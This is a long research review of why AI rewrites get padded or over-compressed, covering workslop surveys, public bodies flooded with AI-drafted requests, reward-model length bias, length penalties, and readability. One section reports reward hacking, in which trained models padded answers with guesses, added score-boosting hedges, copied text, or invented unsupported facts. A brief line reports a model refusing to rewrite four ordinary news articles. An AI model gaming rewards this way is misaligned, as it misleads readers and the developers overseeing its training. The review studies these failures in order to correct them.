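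To find out which step caused the errors, nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". The majority read all 20 arguments meant to agree as disagreeing, so the model had already reversed the opinion when it wrote them. People read the arguments meant to disagree mildly as mild disagreement, but GPT-5.4 labelled them as strong disagreement. So both writing and reading can distort a message. This topic was unusual, though. Across all 112 topics, GPT-5.4 reversed the opinion in 1.8% of cases.

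The model in this experiment received only a position and had to invent the reasons for it. Detailed notes would leave less room for such errors, and recipients usually ask for a summary in words, which can express more than five labels can. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a rewritten email will mislead its reader.

Summaries can also drop facts. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models passed texts on to other models, and the average length fell from about 195 words to about 50. The lost content was mostly not replaced by generic text, and what remained was still on topic. The paper suggests that readers may realize something is missing because the final texts are so short. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested chains of translations, found that repeated steps distorted information. Stricter prompts and control of the temperature setting reduced the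 distortion.

Padding could make a summariser's job harder. The "In short" sentence in the 160-word workshop email leaves out the deadline for telling Priya, which is the only point some recipients have to act on. A model that relied on this sentence for its summary would leave out the deadline too, and a hurried reader could easily miss it.

### Complaints about "workslop"

Office workers have complained about AI text that wastes their time, but the best-known figures come from a single survey. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) popularized the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells coaching, ran the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab, questioning 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025.

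According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of surveyed workers had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop. About 40% of workslop came from colleagues at the same level, and 18% went from staff to their managers.

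BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The monthly figure applied to all 10,000 employees would come to about $22 million a year, so the $9 million total seems to count only the 40% who received workslop.

These figures are weak evidence about padding. Recipients often can't tell whether a colleague used AI, and they may suspect it more when the work is bad. They also had to remember a month of incidents and estimate how long each one took. The survey gives no comparable figure for poor work done without AI, which also takes time to fix. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result, since it presents its own platform as a solution.

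Workslop isn't always long, either. BetterUp's examples include lengthy reports, but also "overly tightened summaries" and code without context. Someone who receives too short a summary has to ask for the missing details, so shortening everything would remove some workslop but create some too. Still, the survey describes the same shift in effort as the reading-time calculation. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, the researchers write that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver".

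### Longer letters or more letters?

Courts and public offices usually have to deal with everything people send them, so they can't ignore long texts as easily as a colleague can. Their total reading time depends on both length and number:

total reading time = number of texts × average words / reading speed

If an office receives 50% more letters and each is twice as long, its staff have three times as much to read, because the two increases multiply. Padding can explain only part of the increase in length and none of the increase in number, so the two need to be considered separately.

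*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in demand. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%), with both changes in 42. In some German social court cases, letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

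Those percentages probably overstate the importance of length. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if somebody had publicly attributed the surge to AI, and officials can recognize AI-written prose more easily than they can explain a rise in requests. The cases also can't prove that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT came out. The researchers judge the strain so far to be moderate.

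British local government lawyers estimate that complaints which used to fill two pages are now often ten times as long, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a digest of a Guardian article from November 2026. If a page holds 400 words, reading time rises from a little over three minutes to 34. The estimate is the lawyers' impression rather than a count, and some of the additional pages may contain relevant facts or arguments.

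Other descriptions suggest that much of the text is unnecessary. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, describes some AI-drafted requests as "very long, repetitive" and full of unrelated comments, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*. Staff then have to work out what the requester wants to know. The office suggests that public bodies ask requesters to check that the final wording reflects the information they need.

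The evidence on the number of requests and complaints is firmer, but the causes of the increase are less certain. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak. Complaints to The Property Ombudsman rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, but *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights among the reasons.

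The largest datasets come from US federal courts. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil cases and found that filings by people without lawyers rose 54.7% after ChatGPT's release, from an average of 4,152 per quarter to 6,423, while filings by people with lawyers fell 3.2%. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise in the share of people who represented themselves, from 11% to 16.8%. According to 404 Media, they also describe these cases as "heavier" because each contains more motions for a judge to handle. More motions mean more documents per case, though the individual documents may not be longer.

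Neither study observed who used AI, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy's data can't prove that AI caused the increase. Cohen-Sasson tried to identify AI use by flagging complaints whose style resembled AI writing. Among complaints not written on a court form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for the others. A court that checks every citation therefore has more work even if the complaint is no longer than before. The extra citations didn't seem to help filers. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others.

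More letters and lawsuits mean more work for readers, but they also have a benefit that padding lacks. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) points out that public services have long limited demand by being slow or difficult to use. When a model makes it easier to write a complaint, some people with good cases will complain for the first time. Cohen-Sasson notes that if more people file and their success rate stays the same, more of them will win.

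Schmitz and colleagues note that limiting how many requests a person can send does little to shorten them. *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Guardian article, reports that some British bodies have instead set word limits for complaints or introduced fixed templates. It also reports that Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft initial replies. That would save staff some reading, but an AI summary could leave out a genuine grievance, and staff would still have to check the facts and make the final decision.

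## Which training changes make reformulations shorter without losing content?

A model that shortened everything would remove some padding but could also drop a deadline or a genuine grievance. A change to training should therefore make the output shorter, keep what the reader needs, and leave the length suited to the task, so that a request for a full report doesn't produce a paragraph. Most experiments measure length directly and treat win rates as a rough sign that the content was kept, but few check whether the length still suits the task.

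### Taking length out of the reward

If a reward model scores longer answers higher, developers can try to remove that advantage before reinforcement learning begins. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred. Training also minimizes this quantity, where corr is a correlation:

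|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

Training pushes the length score to track the number of tokens and the quality score to be independent of it. If people chose a 160-word email over a 100-word one only because it was longer, the length score can account for that choice, so the quality score need not favor the longer email. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

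The reward model was trained on 22,065 comparisons of chat answers. With the correction, the correlation between score and length fell to almost zero (−0.03), while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But much of the preference for longer answers remained. The corrected model scored the answer people preferred higher in 82.4% of pairs where that answer was the longer one, but in only 45.4% where it was the shorter one, up from 39.3% without the correction. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, so these figures imply that the corrected model scored it higher in about 73%, compared with 78% before.

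A likely reason is that the correlation mixes answers to different requests, while the model has to choose between answers to the same request. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they retested a later correction on AlpacaEval. Across all requests, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one.

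*ODIN* provides better evidence about quality than about length, because its main comparisons are between answers of similar length. Eight college students compared answers from models trained with ODIN to answers from models trained with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths tested, roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that methods like ODIN wrongly assume a straight-line relation between length and reward. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. They then retrain the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They alternate between training the two models so that the small network can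 detect any remaining bias.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or fell slightly. A fixed deduction per token can't match this shape because it will be too small for short answers or too large for long ones. Many emails are short enough to fall in the steep part of the curve.

The researchers had each reward model relabel the same 8,000 pairs of answers, then ran DPO on those labels to measure the effect on a chat model's answers. The table gives average lengths in tokens and length-corrected win rates against the same model before DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

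| Reward model that chose the labels | Qwen2.5 7B: tokens (win rate) | Gemma 2 9B: tokens (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 (58.6%) | 267 (57.4%) |
| With a length penalty | 227 (57.7%) | 250 (57.8%) |
| ODIN | 244 (58.9%) | 214 (58.0%) |
| Bias fitting | 174 (62.2%) | 189 (59.5%) |

Bias fitting shortened answers by about 30% compared with the ordinary reward model, and the win rate rose. Scores on tests of multi-turn conversation and instruction following also rose slightly. When the reward models were instead used to pick the best of eight answers from Qwen, ODIN's picks were shorter (115 tokens against 125), but bias fitting's picks won slightly more often.

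This is good evidence that a better reward model can make answers both shorter and better. It is weaker evidence that the shorter answers kept their content, because GPT-4 judged whole answers and nobody checked which facts were lost. Zhao and colleagues also question whether a reward should be completely independent of length, because people sometimes want or ask for a detailed answer.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a stricter definition of an unbiased reward, under which an answer's score should stay the same if only its length changes. Testing this directly requires the same answer at two lengths, which they consider very hard to produce. They therefore use a weaker condition, sorting answers into groups by length and penalizing the reward model when the distribution of scores differs between groups. This can also remove a deserved advantage if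 the longer answers in the data really are better.

With Llama 3 8B, this "causal" reward model led to higher win rates than an ordinary one with a length penalty. Increasing the weight of the new term made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. The results appear only as plots, so it's hard to say how much shorter the trained model's answers became.

Training a reward model not to favor padding may suit reformulation better than open questions, because the source fixes the content. Researchers could write the same email at 70 and 160 words and train the reward model not to score the padded version higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar with verbose rewrites of answers, but it only slightly reduced the mismatch between their reward models' length preferences and people's.

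### What a simple length penalty can damage

The simplest correction keeps the reward model unchanged and deducts points for every token. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. With a deduction of 8 points per 100 tokens, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170. The share of correct answers to open trivia questions also fell, from 56% to 41%, although multiple-choice scores didn't change. The same training without the penalty didn't change trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the drop.

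The model also expressed more confidence, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. Fein and colleagues found that the accuracy of their reward models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of doubt. Deleting "I'm not entirely sure" therefore shortens the response and can also raise its reward score.

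A hedge can be part of an email's content. Sam wrote in the notes that the workshop ends "about noon". Deleting "about" would shorten the email but turn an estimate into a promise.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. They found none with enough published evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another, and for five, quality fell in at least one setting. They recommend measuring confidence and flattery in the trained model's answers as well as length and correctness. For reformulation, comparing each output with its source would be just as important.

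### Rewarding facts and charging for words

A reward designed for reformulation can measure content directly, because there is a source to compare with. The simplest version counts the facts a rewrite keeps and subtracts a price λ for each word:

reward = facts kept − λ × words

Suppose a source contains 10 facts and the model writes three versions.

| Rewrite | Facts kept | Words | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.02 | Reward at λ = 0.05 |
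|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 180 | 10 | 6.4 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 120 | 10 | 7.6 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 70 | 8 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Without a penalty on length, A and B score the same, so training doesn't reward the model for cutting 60 words of padding. With a penalty of λ = 0.02 per word, B scores highest. At λ = 0.05, C scores highest, and two facts are lost. C overtakes B when λ exceeds the number of facts lost divided by the number of words saved, which is 2 / 50 = 0.04. At that threshold, the reward for including one fact equals the penalty for 25 words.

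The formula gives every fact the same weight, though some matter more to the reader. If one of the two missing facts is the deadline for telling Priya, C is a bad email however short it is. Developers could give such facts more weight, but they would first have to know who the reader is and what the reader has to do.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUMONE*, trained a summarizer with a reward much like this one. It summarizes the histories of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. To measure content, the researchers hide about half of the original history and ask a second model to reconstruct the missing parts with the help of the summary. A judge model then scores how much of the hidden text the reconstruction recovered (recall) and how much of the reconstruction was correct (precision). The reward is

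average of (recall + precision) − λ × summary length / maximum length

The summarizer, SumOne, has 2 billion parameters. In the main test, an agent had to search the web or fix software using only its most recent steps and a summary of its earlier work.

| What the agent could read of its earlier work | Search score | Software problems solved | Share of the text kept (search, software) |
|---|---|---|---|
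| Full history | 0.52 | 63% | 100%, 100% |
| Its own summary | 0.44 | 56% | 9%, 26% |
| Summary by the untrained 2B model | 0.29 | 51% | 8%, 23% |
| Summary by SumOne | 0.48 | 59% | 10%, 31% |

Training made SumOne's summaries much more useful but slightly longer than the untrained model's. The reward seems mainly to have taught the model what to keep, while the penalty stopped it from keeping everything. SumOne worked best with the penalty's weight, λ, at 0.1. At 0.01, summaries were needlessly long, and at 0.2 and 0.5, they lost useful information. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the search score from 0.48 to 0.45.

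Checking content by reconstruction also worked better than asking a judge model for its opinion of the summary. With the same data and length penalty, the model trained on the judge's opinion scored 0.41 on search and solved 54% of the software problems. This supports measuring a rewrite's content directly instead of relying on how good it looks. However, even SumOne's summaries lost a lot, scoring 0.47 on a separate test of long-term memory, compared with 0.77 for the full history.

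Other researchers measure content by whether a model can still do a task with the shorter text. *Less Is More* (2025) rewards a summary when a second model, which training doesn't change, uses it to answer a question correctly. A summary can therefore leave out facts that the questions don't cover and still be rewarded.

*Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) applies the idea to job advertisements. The reward depends on how well another model can match people's searches to jobs using the shortened descriptions. Training cut the typical description by 93% while keeping the loss in ranking quality within a 2% limit. Quality dropped sharply when cuts went beyond about 93% to 95%, so a small increase in the length penalty could do much more damage than the previous increase. The 93% figure doesn't show how much of the text applicants could do without, because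 a model can rank jobs using a few facts, but an applicant would also want to know the salary and the closing date.

*EffComp* (2026) varies the reward for compression by question. For each question, a model produces several shortened versions of some documents. Training favours stronger compression if at least one version leads to a correct answer, and otherwise favours the version that kept the most text. A reward like this could suit emails, since it would let a complicated message stay long, but it needs questions that cover everything important to the recipient. For the workshop email, the questions might cover the date, the room, the times, the figures to bring and the deadline for telling Priya.

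A rubric can also cover style and courtesy, which reconstruction tends to ignore. *SAW* (2026) includes one for summaries of Reddit posts. A judge model gives a summary 9 or 10 points for conciseness if every word contributes to the meaning, 3 or 4 if filler makes up 30% of the text, and only 1 or 2 if the summary is nearly as long as the original. The last rule suits summaries but not notes that have to become an email. Sam's 70-word email contains no padding, but it would get 1 or 2 points because it is 1.75 times as long as the notes. A rubric for reformulation would have to allow for the words that the new format and reader require.

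### How models exploit these rewards

A reward for preserving content can still produce padding if the model finds an easier way to earn it. *Cmprsr* (2025) first rewarded shortened texts for keeping the information needed to answer questions, and the model began listing many possible answers. *Cmprsr* then switched to a reward based on a summary of the original text, which is harder to satisfy with a list of guesses.

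*CoRe* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that rewrites search queries for videos. The model learned to add hedging clauses that mentioned several things the user might want, because the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with the videos. The system also cut each query off at a maximum length before scoring it, so words beyond the limit weren't penalised and the increase in length didn't show up in the reward.

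A model trained to summarize can also take a shortcut by copying part of the text. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) trained a summarizer to condense a model's reasoning so that the model could continue from the summary. They rewarded the summarizer when the model predicted the same next words from the summary as from the full text. A plain version of this reward favoured copying the end of the text, because the next words depend mostly on what came just before, so they gave more weight to places where the ending alone wasn't enough to predict the next words.

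In a test on lists of 64 multiplication problems, training raised the share of summaries that stated which problems were already done from 51.8% to 90.0%, and the share of correct answers from 72.9% to 82.2%. Both summarizers had the same limit of 128 tokens, so the improvement came from using the space better. The reward penalizes length only when a summary reaches its limit, so it doesn't discourage padding in a text that is already under the limit.

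A model can also satisfy a content reward by inventing facts. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, argue that a summarizer trained only to help predict the right answers may write plausible text that its source doesn't support. If recipients usually ask where to park, for example, a model could earn reward by guessing that parking is free. MaxIM therefore adds a second reward for staying connected to the source. In tests on scientific reading and conversations with strict token limits, it outperformed prompting, supervised fine-tuning and other reinforcement learning methods.

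Penalizing mistakes without rewarding content makes answers too short. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained for factual accuracy learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding the model for making more claims lengthened its answers again, but the added detail raised the risk of false statements. For an email, it would be better to count only claims that appear in the source, while allowing explanations the reader needs.

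### Training for a requested length

Instead of making every output shorter, developers can train a model to hit a target length. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses this reward:

length reward = e^(−|target − length| / target)

A summary of exactly the target length scores 1, one twice as long scores e^−1 ≈ 0.37, and one half as long scores e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61. In early trials, some summaries were up to five times the target length, which would score only 0.02. Counting tokens controlled length much better than counting sentences, probably because a model can meet a sentence limit by writing longer sentences.

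The reward doesn't determine the right target length. The researchers chose their target using a small set of examples, and they note that users' preferences could change it. If every email had the same target, a message about a room change would tend to be too long and an incident report too short. *Cmprsr* instead sets the target as a share of the source's length, which works for compressing documents but not for expanding notes. Sam's notes need a rewrite 1.75 times their length, while a detailed report might need one only 0.2 times its length.

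*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) comes closer to fitting length to the task. Its developers trained a separate reward model to judge whether a text is too short, too long or about right for the request. Training compares each text's scores for length, writing quality and format with those of other attempts, then averages the three results so that a score with larger numbers doesn't dominate. The system is designed for texts of thousands of words, so its results don't show that the method would work for emails.

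The *LARFT* results suggest that training on examples alone may not be enough to teach a model to follow a word limit. Unlike examples, a reward can penalize a text for being too long.

### What users can do without new training

Asking a model to be brief can cut more text than most of these changes to training. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Poddar and colleagues asked a Claude Haiku model to rewrite solutions to mathematics problems as succinctly as possible. A typical solution shrank from about 2,100 characters to 590, mostly because the model dropped phrases such as "Let us consider".

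The study also used a language model to compress the solutions, as an estimate of how much information they contained. Predictable text takes up little space when compressed, so removing boilerplate should reduce the compressed size less than the length. The rewrites were about 72% shorter, but their compressed size fell by only about 40%, so the cuts removed predictable words more than unpredictable ones. That 40% could still include real steps of the solution, so a reader would need to check that the argument was complete.

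A word limit is more precise than a request for brevity, but the user has to know how many words the task needs. A limit of 160 words would allow all the padding in the long workshop email, and a limit of 50 would force the model to drop content from the 70-word version. Models also don't always follow length instructions. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for a similar word count, it cut more than a fifth of one essay.

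Some developers offer a setting instead, such as the verbosity setting OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It lets people who build software on the model choose low, medium or high. This is useful for a company that wants short replies throughout its product, but they can't use it to specify which facts an email must keep.

Developers have also changed what their reward models learn, but Fein and colleagues found that some overcorrected. An overcorrected reward model affects every model a developer trains with it, whereas a user who sees a bad result can adjust the prompt for that one email.

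For the workshop email, Sam could ask for at most 80 words, list the facts that have to stay, and mention that some readers are new and need "RMA" explained. This prompt specifies the reader, the required content and a suitable length, which the general training methods don't. But the prompt takes time to write, so Sam might finish a 40-word note sooner without a model.

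## Does shorter text read more easily?

A length penalty rewards a model for every word it cuts. Cutting padding saves readers time, but cutting other words can make the rest harder to read. For example, a model could shorten "the deadline for saying how many people want lunch at the supplier workshop" (13 words) to "supplier workshop lunch headcount deadline" (5 words), but some readers would have to read the short version twice.

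*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* estimated this trade-off for news. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 articles without adding or omitting content. The model refused to rewrite four as sensitive, which left 496 pairs. The table gives averages per article.

| | Original | Rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
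| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

Cutting 15 words saved a predicted 1.5 seconds, rather than the roughly 3.4 seconds expected at the original pace, because the remaining words took slightly longer to read. The more a rewrite shortened an article, the more its time per word tended to rise (rank correlation of −0.46 between the changes in word count and time per word).

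The rewrites used longer and rarer words and contained less repetition. Those that changed most in these ways tended to have the largest increases in reading time per word. However, the words in the rewrites were easier to predict from context, which usually speeds up reading.

The reading times in this study are a model's predictions, and nobody read the rewrites. The model had learned from eye-tracking recordings how long people look at each word in context. On texts it hadn't seen, its predictions of the average time per word were off by 15 to 16 milliseconds, more than four times the difference between the originals and the rewrites. Random errors largely cancel out over 496 pairs, as do errors that affect both versions equally. But the model had learned from texts written by people, so it may make a small consistent error on AI text, which could account for the whole difference.

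The average time per word can also rise without any word becoming harder. In a sentence where eight words take 250 milliseconds each and two short ones take 150, the average is 230 milliseconds and the total is 2.3 seconds. If a model deletes the two short words and nothing else changes, the average rises to 250 milliseconds, but the total falls to 2 seconds. Total time is therefore the better measure of reading effort, and the shorter rewrites still took slightly less time in total.

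### Wording that slows readers down

In 2026, people started calling the compressed English of AI coding agents "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng says it expresses fairly complicated relationships concisely and is surprisingly hard to follow for people who haven't spent much time with such agents.

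In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested this impression by counting features that earlier experiments had linked to difficult reading. The table shows four of these features, with examples from the models' texts and longer ways to say the same thing. The researchers also measured how often models used rare word pairs and how far apart they placed grammatically related words.

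| Feature | Example | Longer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that usually needs a living one | "this asymmetry bites" | this asymmetry causes a problem |

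The texts came from casual conversations, coding sessions and school essays. All nine leading models tested used more rare word pairs and more of these inanimate subjects than people did. In conversation, most models also used more stacked nouns, more clauses without "that" and longer gaps between related words.

The human texts weren't an exact match. The researchers compared the conversations with film and television subtitles, and the essays with those of American students in grades 6 to 12, who may write more simply than most adults. So they also compared each sentence with a version that a translation program had turned into Japanese and back into English. This changes the wording but keeps the content roughly the same. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had used it even though a more ordinary wording was available.

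For nearly all of the leading models, the round trip through Japanese made rare word pairs less common, and it mostly did the same for verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that". Translation programs tend to favour common wording, so they would probably remove some unusual phrases from any text. Japanese also has no equivalent of the "that" in "the job that you hate", so whether the word appeared in the final English depended on the program. But the program's habits can't explain the whole result, because the round trip changed texts by Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, much less.

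The changes were generally smaller in the essays than in the conversations and coding sessions. Clark and colleagues suggest that a long exchange makes models more likely to compress what they write. A rewritten email is more like an essay written in response to one prompt than like a long exchange, so these results may overstate how dense a typical reformulation is.

Developers can apparently reduce dense wording while keeping a model capable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the 95% intervals didn't overlap. Both models score well on other tasks.

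A rewrite can also be hard to follow because it leaves out context. According to the blog slhck.info (2026), when a person reviews a report and asks Claude for a corrected version, Claude writes it for someone who has read the first version in detail, unless prompted carefully. This is an anecdote, but it describes a mistake that counting words or difficult constructions would miss.

### Why an optional word can help

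The word "that" in "the job that you hate" adds no facts, so a model trained to save words might always drop it, but people sometimes keep it. According to a theory called uniform information density, speakers choose wording that spreads information evenly, so they add optional words where it would otherwise be too concentrated.

Information here means surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is. If a word has probability P in its context, then

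surprisal = log₂(1 / P)

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 8 has 3 bits.

Levy and Jaeger, in *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*, use the question "How big is the family (that) you cook for?" Without "that", the word "you" tells the listener two things at once: a new clause is starting, and its first word is "you". Its surprisal is the sum of the two parts:

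surprisal of "you" = log₂(1 / P(clause)) + log₂(1 / P("you" if there is a clause))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clause follows "family" 1 time in 8 and that such clauses start with "you" 1 time in 4. If the speaker leaves out "that", the listener gets 3 + 2 = 5 bits from "you" alone. If the speaker includes it, the listener gets 3 bits from "that", which signals the clause, and 2 from "you".

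Both versions total 5 bits, so spreading them over two words makes reading easier only if difficulty rises faster than in proportion to surprisal. If difficulty grows with the square of surprisal, the short version has a difficulty of 5² = 25 and the long one 3² + 2² = 13. If it grows in direct proportion, both have a difficulty of 5.

The evidence is mixed on whether reading time rises faster than surprisal. Juzek (2024), in *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices*, credits earlier work with large-scale evidence that it does. But a 2013 study that Clark and colleagues cite found that a word's probability has a logarithmic effect on reading time, so reading time rises in direct proportion to surprisal.

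Speakers seem to use "that" roughly as the theory predicts. Levy and Jaeger analysed 3,452 clauses from recorded American conversations in which "that" was optional. Speakers left it out more often when the next word was easy to predict. The clause's predictability still mattered after the researchers allowed for other influences, such as clause length and the speed of speech. *Form and function* describes a similar pattern with verbs. Among the verbs in an earlier analysis, speakers were most likely to keep "that" after "worry", which rarely introduces a clause, and least likely after "guess", which nearly always does.

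The theory is weaker as a general account of how people choose between wordings. Juzek tested it on 936 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of choice and found that it did little to predict which version people had used. Juzek also notes that researchers define "even" in different ways and that studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

Evidence about readers and listeners is more relevant to rewriting than evidence about speakers. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) found that people judged sentences less acceptable when information was spread unevenly across them. That supports keeping some redundancy, but only where it prepares the reader for something difficult, as "that" can when it comes just before an unexpected clause. "Please do not hesitate to reach out" at the end of an email is redundant without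 preparing the reader for anything.

### What a length penalty does to grammar

Clark and colleagues then tested whether training a model to save words makes it drop optional ones. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Many of the sentences had two correct versions that differed by one token, such as "knew (that) the answer was wrong". A program accepted both versions, and the reward was

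reward = correctness (1 or 0) − λ × tokens

The training method was Dr. GRPO, and half of the runs also used a drift penalty, known as the KL penalty, with a weight β of 0.04. According to the formula given earlier for the best balance between reward and drift, one extra token in the long version multiplies the odds of the short version by e^(λ / β). If the original model chose each version half the time, this gives:

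| λ, the penalty per token | Odds multiplied by | Predicted share of short versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 92% |

Without the KL penalty, there is no such balance, and even a tiny length penalty keeps pushing the model towards the short version until training ends.

The results fit this account. Without the KL penalty, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time in both constructions it had practised, even with the smallest length penalty. With the KL penalty, the share of short versions rose more gradually as λ increased. With neither penalty, the share ended up anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the random numbers used in training. So a model can develop a rigid habit by chance, but with the length penalty, that habit was always to use the short version.

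The preference spread to closely related constructions that weren't in the training, such as "was sure (that) the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so (that) we could follow along". Of four less similar choices, only one shifted. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only without the KL penalty. Its choices between active and passive sentences and between "to" and "in order to" didn't shift. Neither did its choice between "all the cookies" and "all of the cookies", but the original model already preferred the short version, which left little room for change.

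This experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that such a penalty made the leading models' writing dense. Clark and colleagues suggest that verifiable-reward training has a similar effect because it rewards correct answers whether or not people can follow them easily, but they couldn't observe the leading models' training. In the Olmo family, rare word pairs became more of a problem from the base model to the instruct model to the reasoning model. That fits the idea, but those models differ in many other ways.

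Rewarding evenness directly is also risky. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, replaced SimPO's reward with measures of how evenly an answer spreads its information. When they rewarded only evenness across the whole answer, Mistral 7B's answers became nearly five times as long, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 19.2% to 5.4%. They suspect the model was earning reward with long, predictable nonsense, which spreads its information very evenly.

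Their final version instead discourages sudden jumps between neighbouring tokens while letting the answer as a whole vary. It performed about as well as SimPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, its length-corrected win rate for Llama 3 8B was 49.0%, compared with 51.9% for SimPO. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, it was 63.2%, compared with 60.8% for SimPO. Since the judges were models, these scores don't show whether people found the answers easier to read.

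### What people understand

The best evidence from human readers comes from a Google experiment described in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash simplify 31 passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance while keeping all the information. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simplified versions or both, and asked them multiple-choice questions.

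People answered 48.2% of the questions correctly with the simplified versions and 44.3% with the originals. The improvement was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles. The overall benefit was about the same when people couldn't look back at the text, so the simplified versions did more than make answers easier to find.

The paper prints the passages for the three questions that improved most, and all three simplified versions are 25% to 47% longer than the originals. Much of the extra text explains terms, such as "substances that control the immune system" for "immunomodulatory factors".

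The experiment changed vocabulary, sentence structure and length together, so length may not be what helped. Performance improved most, by 38 percentage points, on a question about what happens to the lungs in people with a certain disease. The sentence that seems to answer it has 25 words in the original, and the two sentences that replace it have 26 in total. The simplified version mainly uses plainer words, such as "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly" instead of "gas exchange is impaired".

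Shorter text can also be associated with better understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used AI coding agents understood their code better when it had fewer lines and comments. But longer programs may be harder to understand in any case, and comments in code serve a different purpose from definitions in an article.

In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) measured learning and reading time. Thirty science and engineering students answered questions about research topics before and after reading a news article, a paper's abstract, or a social media post or thread. Scores before reading were low in all three groups.

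| Text | Score after reading (out of 100) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 80 | 168 seconds |
| Abstract | 75 | 92 seconds |
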